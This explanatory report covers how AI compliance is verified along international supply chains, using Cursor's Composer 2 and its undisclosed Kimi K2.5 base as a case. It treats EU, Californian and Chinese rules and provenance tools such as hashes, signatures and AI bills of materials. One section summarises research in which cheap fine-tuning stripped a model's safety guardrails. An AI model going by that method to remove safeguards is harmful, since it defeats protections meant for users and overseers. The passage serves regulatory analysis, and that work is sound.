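# Verifying AI compliance across international supply chains

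## What has to be verified, and why does it cross borders?

Verifying AI compliance means checking whether the companies that make, change and run an AI model have followed the laws, licences and contracts that bind them. The check has to cover the AI supply chain, which is the sequence of parties that supply data, train a model, modify it, host it and use it. These parties are often in different countries. A regulator can demand documents from firms on its own territory, but a firm abroad may hold the facts it needs and have no duty to provide them. Customers face the same problem with fewer powers, and so do governments that want to know what a rival is building.

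### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, a US company that makes an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2. In the launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor attributed the improvement over its earlier models to "our first continued pretraining run". Pretraining is the broad first stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of data. Continued pretraining starts from a model that somebody has already pretrained, and the post did not name that model.

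The model was Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI in Beijing. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. A developer posting under the name Fynn identified it within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent the editor's traffic through a local proxy server, which relays requests and lets its owner read them, and found the model name `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast` in an outgoing request. Anysphere is Cursor's parent company, "k2p5" is evidently K2.5, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on scores for the tasks it attempts. Cursor had blocked such interception in the previous version, Composer 1.5. The new version lacked that block, which Fynn called "probably an oversight", and Cursor quickly restored it.

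Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the base model the same day and said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks AI also describes Composer 2 as building on Kimi. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named the base before the end of the month.

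Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence, with one added condition. In the *Modified MIT License* (2025) for Kimi K2, the condition covers any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it and has either "more than 100 million monthly active users" or monthly revenue of "more than 20 million US dollars", or the equivalent in another currency. Such a product must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2" on its user interface. The K2.5 licence keeps both thresholds and changes the name to "Kimi K2.5".

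Cursor had over a million daily users, far below the user threshold, but meeting the revenue threshold alone is enough. *Cursor Ships Composer 2* puts its revenue at an annual rate of 2 billion dollars in February 2026, or about 167 million a month, which is roughly eight times that threshold. On the public licence alone, Cursor therefore appears to have owed Moonshot a visible credit in the editor itself, and a line in a blog post would not have met the condition. Whether Cursor broke any obligation is harder to say. The partnership with Fireworks may have rested on separate terms, and Moonshot did not mention the attribution clause in its statement.

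### What a verifier would ask at each stage

Someone may need to check an AI model at any of five stages: data, training, modification, hosting and deployment. Composer 2 went through all five, and the questions differ at each stage.

A verifier wants to know what data the model learned from, where it came from and whether the developer had the right to use it. Sanger told Bloomberg at the launch that Composer 2 had learned only from code, according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*. That can be true only of the training Cursor added. Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor started from, is a general model that Moonshot trained on images and text on top of an earlier model, Kimi-K2-Base, according to Microsoft's catalogue entry *FW Kimi K2.5*. Even for the added training, Cursor's researchers describe the data mix as "code-dominated", a weaker claim than Sanger's.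 His statement therefore gave buyers no grounds to conclude that the product had been trained without personal data or copyrighted pictures.

Questions about training concern who trained the model, where, on which chips, with what safety tests, and with how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used). For the base model, Moonshot has that information. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* lists the weights as available but notes that the public repository contains no training code, so an outsider can run the model but cannot reproduce its training. Robinson's "quarter" is also hard to check. It implies that Cursor used three times as much compute as went into the base, and a verifier would need records from two companies in two countries to confirm this. The ratio may matter legally because it bears on whether Cursor would count as the provider of a new model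 in the EU.

When a model is modified, verifiers need to know what changed and whether tests of the old model still hold for the new one. Cursor's changes were large. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, usually takes far less computation than the original training, but Cursor's took more. Cursor first continued the pretraining, mostly on sequences of about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then for a shorter phase on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, and then briefly on selected coding tasks. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model worked through simulated programming sessions and training strengthened the behavior that earned good scores.

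That last step would be hard to inspect because Cursor trained Composer 2 in several places. The training job used graphics processors in three regions and ordinary processors in four, and Fireworks ran the model's practice sessions on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the changes in the weights to shared cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the current model. The changes came to a few gigabytes, for a model with about a trillion parameters. After the first copy, someone watching the network for a complete model crossing a border would have seen only these small files of changes.

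At the hosting stage, the verifier checks which model is answering, whose machines it runs on, and who can read what users type. Microsoft offers Kimi K2.5 in its own catalogue, but Fireworks runs it. Microsoft warns that the two companies share data, that different compliance rules apply, and that customers must judge whether this suits them. A firm that signs a contract with Microsoft can therefore end up using a Chinese developer's model hosted by Fireworks.

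Deployment comes last. A deployer, in EU law, is a party that uses an AI system in its own professional activity, and Cursor had 50,000 business customers who might fit that description. A verifier wants to know what people use the model for, with what safeguards, and which version was running when something went wrong. Frequent updates complicate the last question. On its product page, *Composer*, Cursor describes a method that uses real user interactions as training signals and ships an improved model several times a day. A model tested on Monday may no longer be in use on Tuesday, and a programmer's session in one country may feed the next version for all the others. Ownership can also change. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent on 14 August 2026, as tbreak reported, so questions about Composer 2 now go to a different owner.

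### Declaration, evidence and enforcement

Compliance involves a company's declaration about its model, the evidence for that declaration, and enforcement when the declaration is false. One can be present without another, as happened with Composer 2, though discussions of compliance often treat all three as one.

A declaration is anything the company states, such as the launch post, Robinson's figure for compute, or Sanger's remark about code. The launch post contained nothing false about the base model, but it was misleading because of what Cursor left out. A rule requiring the company to name the base model would have prohibited that omission, while a rule against false statements alone would not.

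Evidence is something that would probably look different if the declaration were untrue. The intercepted model name meets that test fairly well, because Cursor had little reason to put another company's name on an unrelated model. But Cursor chose that label and could have changed it. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote, and if Cursor had done so before the launch, the same interception would have revealed nothing. An investigator would then have had to examine the model itself, for instance by testing whether its behaviour shows which model it was built from. In practice, Cursor's admission settled the matter, and it deserves some weight because it embarrassed the company. The statements from Moonshot and Fireworks agree with it, though both companies gain from the publicity. Robinson's figure for compute is weaker evidence, because it flattered Cursor and rests on Cursor's word.

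Enforcement needs a party that has both the right and the will to act. Moonshot owns the copyright in Kimi, but it chose to congratulate Cursor rather than enforce it. Cursor promised to name the base model next time, and did so. The *Composer* page states that the successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi K2.5 and that 85% of its compute went into Cursor's additional training. Publicity produced that correction, but it would have been a poor substitute for enforcement if the hidden fact had been, say, a failed safety test. A failed test leaves no identifying name in the traffic, and no business partner would be proud to announce it.

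### Hashes and digital signatures

Nearly every proposal for producing better evidence uses two tools from cryptography. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. A common method called SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes the string to one that begins 185f8db3. The fingerprint is the same length for a five-letter word as for a trillion-parameter model, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

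If Moonshot publishes the hash of Kimi K2.5, a company that downloads the model can recalculate the hash to check whether it has exactly the file Moonshot released. Changing even one parameter would change the hash. After Cursor's training, the hash of Composer 2 would therefore look nothing like Kimi's, just as the two strings above have nothing visible in common. Comparing the hashes would not show whether one model was derived from the other.

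A digital signature ties a file or statement to the holder of a secret key. RSA, a classic signature scheme, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose Moonshot publishes 33 and 3, keeps 7 secret, and wants to sign a statement whose hash, shrunk for the example, is 4. Moonshot raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public numbers by raising 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the statement's hash. If someone had changed the statement so that its hash was 5, the two numbers would not match and the check would fail. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the secret number from the public ones.

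With these tools Moonshot could sign the statement "the file with hash A is Kimi K2.5", and Cursor could sign "we made the file with hash B by further training of the file with hash A". A customer in a third country who could reliably tell whose key was whose could then confirm that each statement came from the holder of the right key and that nobody had changed it since. Cursor could not plausibly disown its statement later, which would help anyone enforcing a rule. But a signature does not guarantee that a statement is true or complete, and Cursor's launch post would have been just as incomplete if Cursor had signed it.

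Cursor's customers also can't calculate the hash of Composer 2's weights themselves, because they never receive the file. They only send requests over a network and get answers back. A published hash is useful to them only if the host can also prove which file its machines have loaded.

### Legal duties built into the technology

Some governments want such checks built into AI systems and run by default. On 23 January 2026, the office of India's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, released a white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*. A techno-legal approach "embeds governance directly into the design and operation of AI systems" (Free Press Journal, *Indian Govt Unveils White Paper On Techno-Legal Framework To Strengthen AI Governance*, 2026). The proposal involves no separate AI law. It builds on existing statutes, such as the Digital Personal Data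 Protection Act 2023, and adds technical means of carrying them out, including model audits and privacy-enhancing technologies (Werner, *India Unveils Techno-Legal Framework to Embed Governance Into AI Systems by Design*, 2026). The law firm AMLEGALS lists standardised automated checks and audit trails among the proposal's foundations, along with the aim of turning domestic legal requirements into technical controls that work across borders (*Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"*).

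For Moonshot's attribution clause, the idea might work by attaching a signed record to the weights that names the base model. The host's software would refuse to load a model without a record, and the editor would display the name from it, so nobody at Cursor would have to remember to mention Kimi. The scheme would share the weaknesses of existing signatures, since it relies on the company to write an honest record and on a host abroad to be willing to run the check.

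The Indian plan also has a gap on supply chains. Its five lifecycle stages are data collection, protection of data in use, training and model assessment, safe inference (the running of a finished model) and trusted agents. None of these, at least by name, covers the point where one company takes over another's model and changes it. The plan also relies on India's digital public infrastructure, such as the Aadhaar identity system and the DigiLocker document store (Independent Directors Databank, 2026). If one company trained a model in Beijing and another modified it on American and European machines, most of the model's development would have taken place outside the reach of those systems before it arrived in India.

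The white paper creates no duties. On its page *Artificial Intelligence*, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes the series as explanatory and writes that the views in it "should not be construed as formal policy positions".

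## Who answers for a model after others have changed it?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers a case that the Indian plan leaves out, in which one company takes over another's model and changes it. A company's duties depend on what it does with the model, so a customer can take on a developer's obligations. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a study of the Act's definitions, describes duties that pass along the supply chain through compulsory exchanges of information. These exchanges are useful to a verifier because each should leave a document, but they have gaps, several of which occur when a model passes from one company to another.

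### The four roles

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is a set of trained parameters, and a system is the product built around it, such as a code editor or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks and go into many products. Its provider is the party that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes "systemic risk", meaning dangers specific to the most advanced models, and the provider has further duties.

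A downstream modifier changes somebody else's model. A system provider builds a product on a model and sells it under its own name. A deployer is a business that uses the product. Cursor may hold several of these roles, since it modifies a model and sells the editor that runs on it. The Act has no separate role for a host such as Fireworks AI. When a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository, the Commission treats the developer as the provider.

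### What each party must tell the next

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model provider to prepare two sets of documents. The first is a technical file on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, which the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) can request. The second is for companies that intend to build a system on the model. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

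The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, its licence, and the type and provenance of its training data. The list has no item for training compute or for the base model. The Commission's published questions and answers place computational resources in the file for the authorities, so a downstream company may never receive the number its own legal status depends on. A provider might have to name the base model when describing how it developed its own, but a less forthcoming provider could fill in every listed item without mentioning that its model began as Kimi K2.5.

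Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless the model has systemic risk, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. Whether Kimi K2.5 qualifies depends on Moonshot's unusual licence. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts licences that require credit to the original developer, but rejects those that require a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users. Moonshot's clause has a user threshold, but requires only credit above it. The licence probably qualifies, although the guidelines do not discuss such a clause. If it does, Article 53 gives Cursor no right to any documents about Kimi.

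*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four more duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55 gives companies that build on the model no right to see the test results.

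The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 25* concerns high-risk systems, meaning those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, or as safety components of regulated products. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its name on it, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on a provider's duties without changing the model's parameters.

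The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), an amending law, specifies this help and allows fines for withholding it. The required help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

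Some information also has to go back up the supply chain. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the system's provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 26 does not require anyone to pass this report to the developer of the underlying model, although Article 55 requires that developer to keep track of serious incidents if its model has systemic risk.

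### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify how much a modifier must change a model before becoming the provider of a new one. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines reserve that status for modifiers whose changes significantly alter a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use compute as an indicator, so a modifier is presumed to become a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

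The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Further training on a million documents, for example, takes roughly ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. A change above the one-third threshold probably also involves a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

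If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the unknown figure with a legal threshold. The modifier then compares its own compute with a third of that threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model (a third of 10^23) and about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk (a third of 10^25).

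These fallbacks can be much stricter than the main rule. If a base model took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, a modifier who knows this can use up to 2 × 10^24 before becoming a provider, while one who doesn't know it has to stop at 3.3 × 10^22, about one-sixtieth as much. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure, but base developers have less reason to supply it, and Annex XII does not require them to.

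A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for what it changed. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary must cover the data it added. If the base model already had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. For an ordinary modified model, then, two companies each provide part of the documentation. If the base developer has the open-source exemption, much of the documentation for the base model may not exist.

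The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission has indicated in later questions and answers that obligations may also shift with a company's operational control over the resulting system.

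### Composer 2 under the rule

Cursor's public statements provide a worked example. If the Kimi base accounted for a quarter of the total compute, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the original model. The threshold is one third of the original compute, so Cursor exceeded it by a factor of nine. For the successor, Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%, which is about 5.7 times the original compute and about 17 times the threshold. In general, a modifier exceeds the threshold once its own training makes up more than a quarter of the total compute.

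This is an illustration, not a legal finding, and it depends on figures that Cursor reported about itself. The guidelines allow a 30% error in estimates of training compute, which hardly matters when Cursor's figure is nine times the threshold. What Cursor counted could matter more, because for an ordinary model the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate practice sessions, and the guidelines do not make clear whether that part counts. Still, Composer 2 would fall to the threshold only if eight ninths of Cursor's claimed compute did not count.

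A better defence for Cursor would be that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. The Commission counts code as text, but it excludes models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, and it gives speech transcription as one example. A programming model built from a general-purpose one is harder to classify. Composer 2 may still be able to explain a contract or summarize a meeting, and an investigator could test how well it does so.

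Cursor could also face the Article 55 duties, even though Moonshot, on the base model alone, would fall below the threshold for systemic risk. When a company starts from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute behind those weights toward the threshold of 10^25 operations. If Cursor's ratio is right, Composer 2's total is four times Kimi K2.5's, so it would exceed the threshold if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot's published figures suggest that it did. Kimi uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and K2.5 on roughly another 15 trillion. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 5.9 × 10^24 operations, which would put Composer 2 at about 2.3 × 10^25.

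Companies have an incentive to understate the base model's share if they want credit for their own work, and to overstate it if they want to avoid a provider's duties.

The Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Cursor is a provider, releasing a new version every few hours would therefore not create a new model each time, but Cursor would have to keep the documentation up to date.

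### Small changes that remove safeguards

The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), broke the safety guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than 20 cents. By the estimate above, fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 on a far larger set of a million tokens would take about 2 × 10^17 operations, roughly one ten-millionth of the one-third threshold.

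The guidelines leave the European Commission some room to respond, because they treat compute only as an indicator. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Stripping the safeguards from a very capable model could plausibly meet that test, however little compute it took. But the Commission tells developers in its questions and answers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and it ties those circumstances to the one-third compute threshold. A small firm that relied on this advice could reasonably complain if the Commission later ignored the threshold.

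Another answer is that the original provider should remain responsible. The Commission justifies the modification threshold partly by arguing that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risks. This implies that a provider can foresee the effects of small ones, and the cheap removal of safeguards is among the most foreseeable changes to an open-weight model. The provider would then have to consider it in the risk assessment that Article 55 requires. However, Article 55 does not apply to models below the systemic-risk threshold, which would include Kimi K2.5 if the estimate above is right.

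### When a developer excludes the EU market

The Act can apply to a developer that supplies only firms outside the EU. Suppose Moonshot provided a model to a company in Singapore, which built it into a product and sold the product in Germany. The European Commission would regard the model as having entered the EU market with the product, and Moonshot as the model's provider. If Moonshot had excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including inside other companies' products, the Singaporean company would be the model's provider instead.

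That company would be worse off than a modifier, because the guidelines limit a modifier's duties to what it changed but set no such limit for the company. It would have to document training it did not carry out and summarize data it may never have seen, and it would need help from a supplier that has declined responsibility. A careful buyer would get those records before signing or choose another model.

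Some developers do write such exclusions. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video model, looks like a clear one, since it does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea and forbids use there. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2 is more doubtful. It withholds the rights to the image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU but lets Europeans use products that contain those models, so Meta plainly expects some use in the EU. The Kimi licence has no territorial limit, so Moonshot would remain the provider of the base model.

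### When the duties apply

Press accounts give conflicting dates for the high-risk rules because the dates have changed. The original Act set a general start date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start to when technical standards became available, but legislators settled on fixed dates, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) recounts. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The table follows the amending law's text and the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

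| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including Articles 53 and 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Articles 25 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

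The duty to help a successor under Article 25 does not take effect before December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Composer 2 came out in March 2026, so any duties Cursor has as a model provider applied from the launch, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Moonshot might have until August 2027 to comply. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and later developed it into K2.5. The Commission takes a broad view of a model's lifecycle, so Moonshot could argue that K2 and K2.5 are one model with the later deadline. The Commission could reply that training on another 15 trillion tokens amounts to a new pretraining run.

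### California and China draw the line elsewhere

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses an absolute threshold. It covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. On the estimate above, Composer 2 used about a quarter of that amount, so it would fall outside California's law despite reaching nine times the EU threshold.

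Conversely, a company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 crosses California's threshold, though the addition is well below a third of the original. If a different company made the addition, its position is less clear, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. Someone who uses little computing power to strip the safeguards from another firm's frontier model would probably not qualify, so the Californian law handles that case no better than the European one.

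Federal pressure on such state laws has not changed them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for federal legislation to override them. The order did not amend SB 53, because a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. Overriding the law would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

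China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to whoever offers generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. That provider is responsible for the content as its producer, and must use training data and base models from lawful sources. Responsibility does not depend on a compute threshold, which avoids the weakness of the one-third rule. A company that uses little compute to remove a model's safeguards and then offers the result to the Chinese public is fully responsible for it. However, the Measures exclude research and development that is not offered to the public, and they give regulators little control over a model whose developer releases the weights for others to run abroad.

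### Many hands, and what contracts can do

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to find one who had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame. Philosophers and lawyers call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended it to companies linked by flows of data in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). They describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can no longer see who else is involved. For example, a firm may know its supplier well but know very little about that supplier's own suppliers.

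The one-third rule can make the problem worse. If four firms modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute used so far, none crosses the threshold, provided that the model each firm received counts as the original. The final model has had almost three times the training compute of the first, and nearly two thirds of that compute came from firms that do not count as providers. The first developer is still the provider of the model it released, but it may know nothing about the last three firms.

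Contracts can fill some of these gaps. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component must specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. A buyer could use this agreement to obtain what Annex XII leaves out, such as the training compute, the name of the base model, and notice whenever the supplier changes the weights. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which would help small firms that cannot negotiate their own.

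Open-weight models are hard to fit into this scheme. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but the European Commission's text explicitly excludes general-purpose models from the exemption. A hospital supplier that downloads Kimi K2.5 and builds a high-risk system on it would apparently need a written agreement with Moonshot, which may not know the supplier exists. The public licence could perhaps serve as that agreement, but it contains none of the required information. The AI Office was still drafting guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain when CERRE reported in June 2026.

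A contract also binds only the parties who signed it. Cursor's terms with Fireworks AI give Cursor's customers no claim against Moonshot, and a regulator may not know the terms exist. Suppliers can still invoke trade secrets, which Article 25 protects. A large developer that sells to thousands of firms on standard terms can refuse to promise more, and the buyer must then accept those terms or find another model.

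## What records can travel with a model from one company to the next?

A record attached to a model's files, unlike a contract, can reach anyone who downloads them, including firms the developer has never heard of. The leading proposal is the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. Manufacturers have long kept similar lists for physical products, and software companies adopted the idea for the libraries in their programs, as *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes.

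### What an AI bill of materials contains

Many developers already publish a model card, a page for human readers on what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A bill of materials records a model's origins in fixed fields that a program can search. If a dataset turns out to contain stolen medical records, a company that runs 300 models could find the affected ones with a single query instead of having someone read 300 model cards. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) explain in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* that model cards supply much of the content for the bills.

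Most bills of materials use either SPDX, a Linux Foundation format that dates from 2010, or CycloneDX, a format from the security organization OWASP that dates from 2017. *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) compares the two. Their designers built them for ordinary software, and later versions added fields for models and datasets.

On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of minimum elements for AI. The table shows how some of these elements might look for a company's fine-tuned version of Kimi K2.5.

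| Field | Example entry | What a buyer with the model's files can check |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Moonshot AI and the company that fine-tuned the model | Who signed the record |
| Hash | The fingerprint of each weight file | Whether the files match |
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, with its hash | Whether Moonshot published that hash, but not whether training started from that model |
| Licence | Moonshot's modified MIT licence, with a link to the text | Whether it agrees with the licence of the named base model |
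| Datasets | Name, origin, licence and hash of each | Very little without the data |

The G7 list separates the producer of a model from the author of the record, because someone other than the producer can write the record. An author who has no access to the model's files should enter the hash as unknown. The list has no separate field for the base model. It mentions the base model as an example of what to put in the model's description, and a general field for dependencies can record that one component is "largely derived" from another. SPDX and CycloneDX record this more precisely, through a "descendantOf" relationship in SPDX and a list of ancestors in CycloneDX. The G7 list also has no element for training compute, so a company that modifies the model could have a complete record and still lack the figure it needs for the EU's one-third rule.

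### Signing the files

A large model usually consists of dozens of weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. To sign it, Moonshot would compute the hash of every file and list the hashes beside the file names. It would then sign the list with its secret key and publish the list and signature with the model. That one signature covers every file. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because an attacker could combine this month's weights with last year's configuration file and every signature would still be valid.

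After downloading the model, a buyer recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, makes sure that no file is missing or extra, and checks the signature with Moonshot's public key. It is harder to confirm that the key belongs to Moonshot. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, handles this by having the signer log in with an existing account, such as a company email address. It then issues a certificate that ties a key to that account for a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. The buyer then only needs to know which account to expect. A signature from a lookalike account would still be mathematically valid, so the buyer's software should reject any signer not approved in advance.

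A model's signatures can easily become separated from its bill of materials. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) maps a list of useful fields onto two bill-of-materials formats, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. It finds that only CycloneDX has a place for the hash of every file, and that neither format has a place for the model's signatures. The signatures may therefore have to travel as a separate file, which a company can forget to copy with the model.

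### Linking a fine-tuned model to its base

A signed list of hashes identifies a finished model but does not connect it to an earlier one. To connect them, a company has to sign a statement about the step in between. In-toto is an open standard for such statements. Each statement identifies an output by its hash and describes how it was produced. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies the details to record for a build step, including the platform that ran the step, the instructions it followed and the hashes of the inputs.

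For Composer 2, the output would be Cursor's weights and the inputs would include Kimi K2.5. A verifier with Moonshot's signed list could check the input hash against that list, then repeat the check for each earlier step until the records ran out.

SLSA also grades the evidence. The lowest level only requires that a record exist. The second requires the build platform to generate and sign the record, and the third also requires the platform to stop its users from forging it. For a model, the signer would be the company whose computers did the training, which usually has less reason than the developer to hide a base model. But Cursor spread its training over several regions and relied on Fireworks AI for part of it, so perhaps no single platform could sign a record of the whole process.

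Researchers have built tools that write such records during training. Those that Erfan and colleagues describe include AIBoMGen, which produces a signed bill of materials with in-toto statements and dataset hashes, and Atlas, which also uses protected hardware and a public log.

### One record, three companies

Suppose Moonshot signs a complete record for Kimi K2.5. A firm in Singapore fine-tunes the model to review contracts and publishes the new weights. A German company converts those weights to another file format and builds them into a product that earns $25 million a month.

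The Singaporean firm might leave the base model out of its record. Its signature would still be valid and its hashes would match its files, so automated checks would pass unless they require that field. The new hashes can't be traced back to Kimi, so the German company would need an ancestry test, which looks for traces of one model in another. The firm could also name the wrong base model, perhaps one with a better reputation. The hash in its record would match that model's published hash, because anyone can copy a published hash.

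Licence terms can also be lost. SPDX has short identifiers for common licences, such as "MIT", while an unusual licence needs a custom entry with its own text. If the Singaporean firm enters "MIT" for Moonshot's modified version, the record will omit the condition about giving credit. That condition applies to the German company because its revenue is above the 20-million-dollar threshold, but the company would not learn this from the record it received.

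The conversion then changes every hash. The German company might choose GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers, and might also quantize the weights, which means storing each number less precisely to save memory. Even a conversion that preserved every parameter exactly would produce different files, so neither of the earlier signatures would match the files the German company's customers have.

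This break is the easiest to repair. The company can sign a statement that lists the original files' hashes and the conversion tool, version and settings. Conversion is often exactly repeatable, so a verifier with the original files could rerun it and compare the results, which is rarely practical for training. But *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* finds no clear place in either format for the quantization method, so the German company would have to record it somewhere else.

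### How much information is missing in practice

Erfan and colleagues measured the gaps in model documentation on Hugging Face, a public repository that held about 2.9 million models when they collected their data. They took the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and used an OWASP tool to generate a bill of materials for each from its public information. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Every bill had the required technical structure, and 73% included a licence. Only 39% named a dataset, 17% described technical limitations and 10% contained a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text there.

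The tool probably caused some of these gaps. For example, it left the field for intended use empty in every bill, and it is unlikely that none of so many model cards stated one. The study also did not count how often developers fail to name the base model.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces licences across about two million models on Hugging Face and counts how often a model's licence differs from that of its parent, the model it was built from. Google's Gemma licence, which restricts some uses, most often changes to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. The method requires a known parent, so the count leaves out models whose developers conceal the parent.

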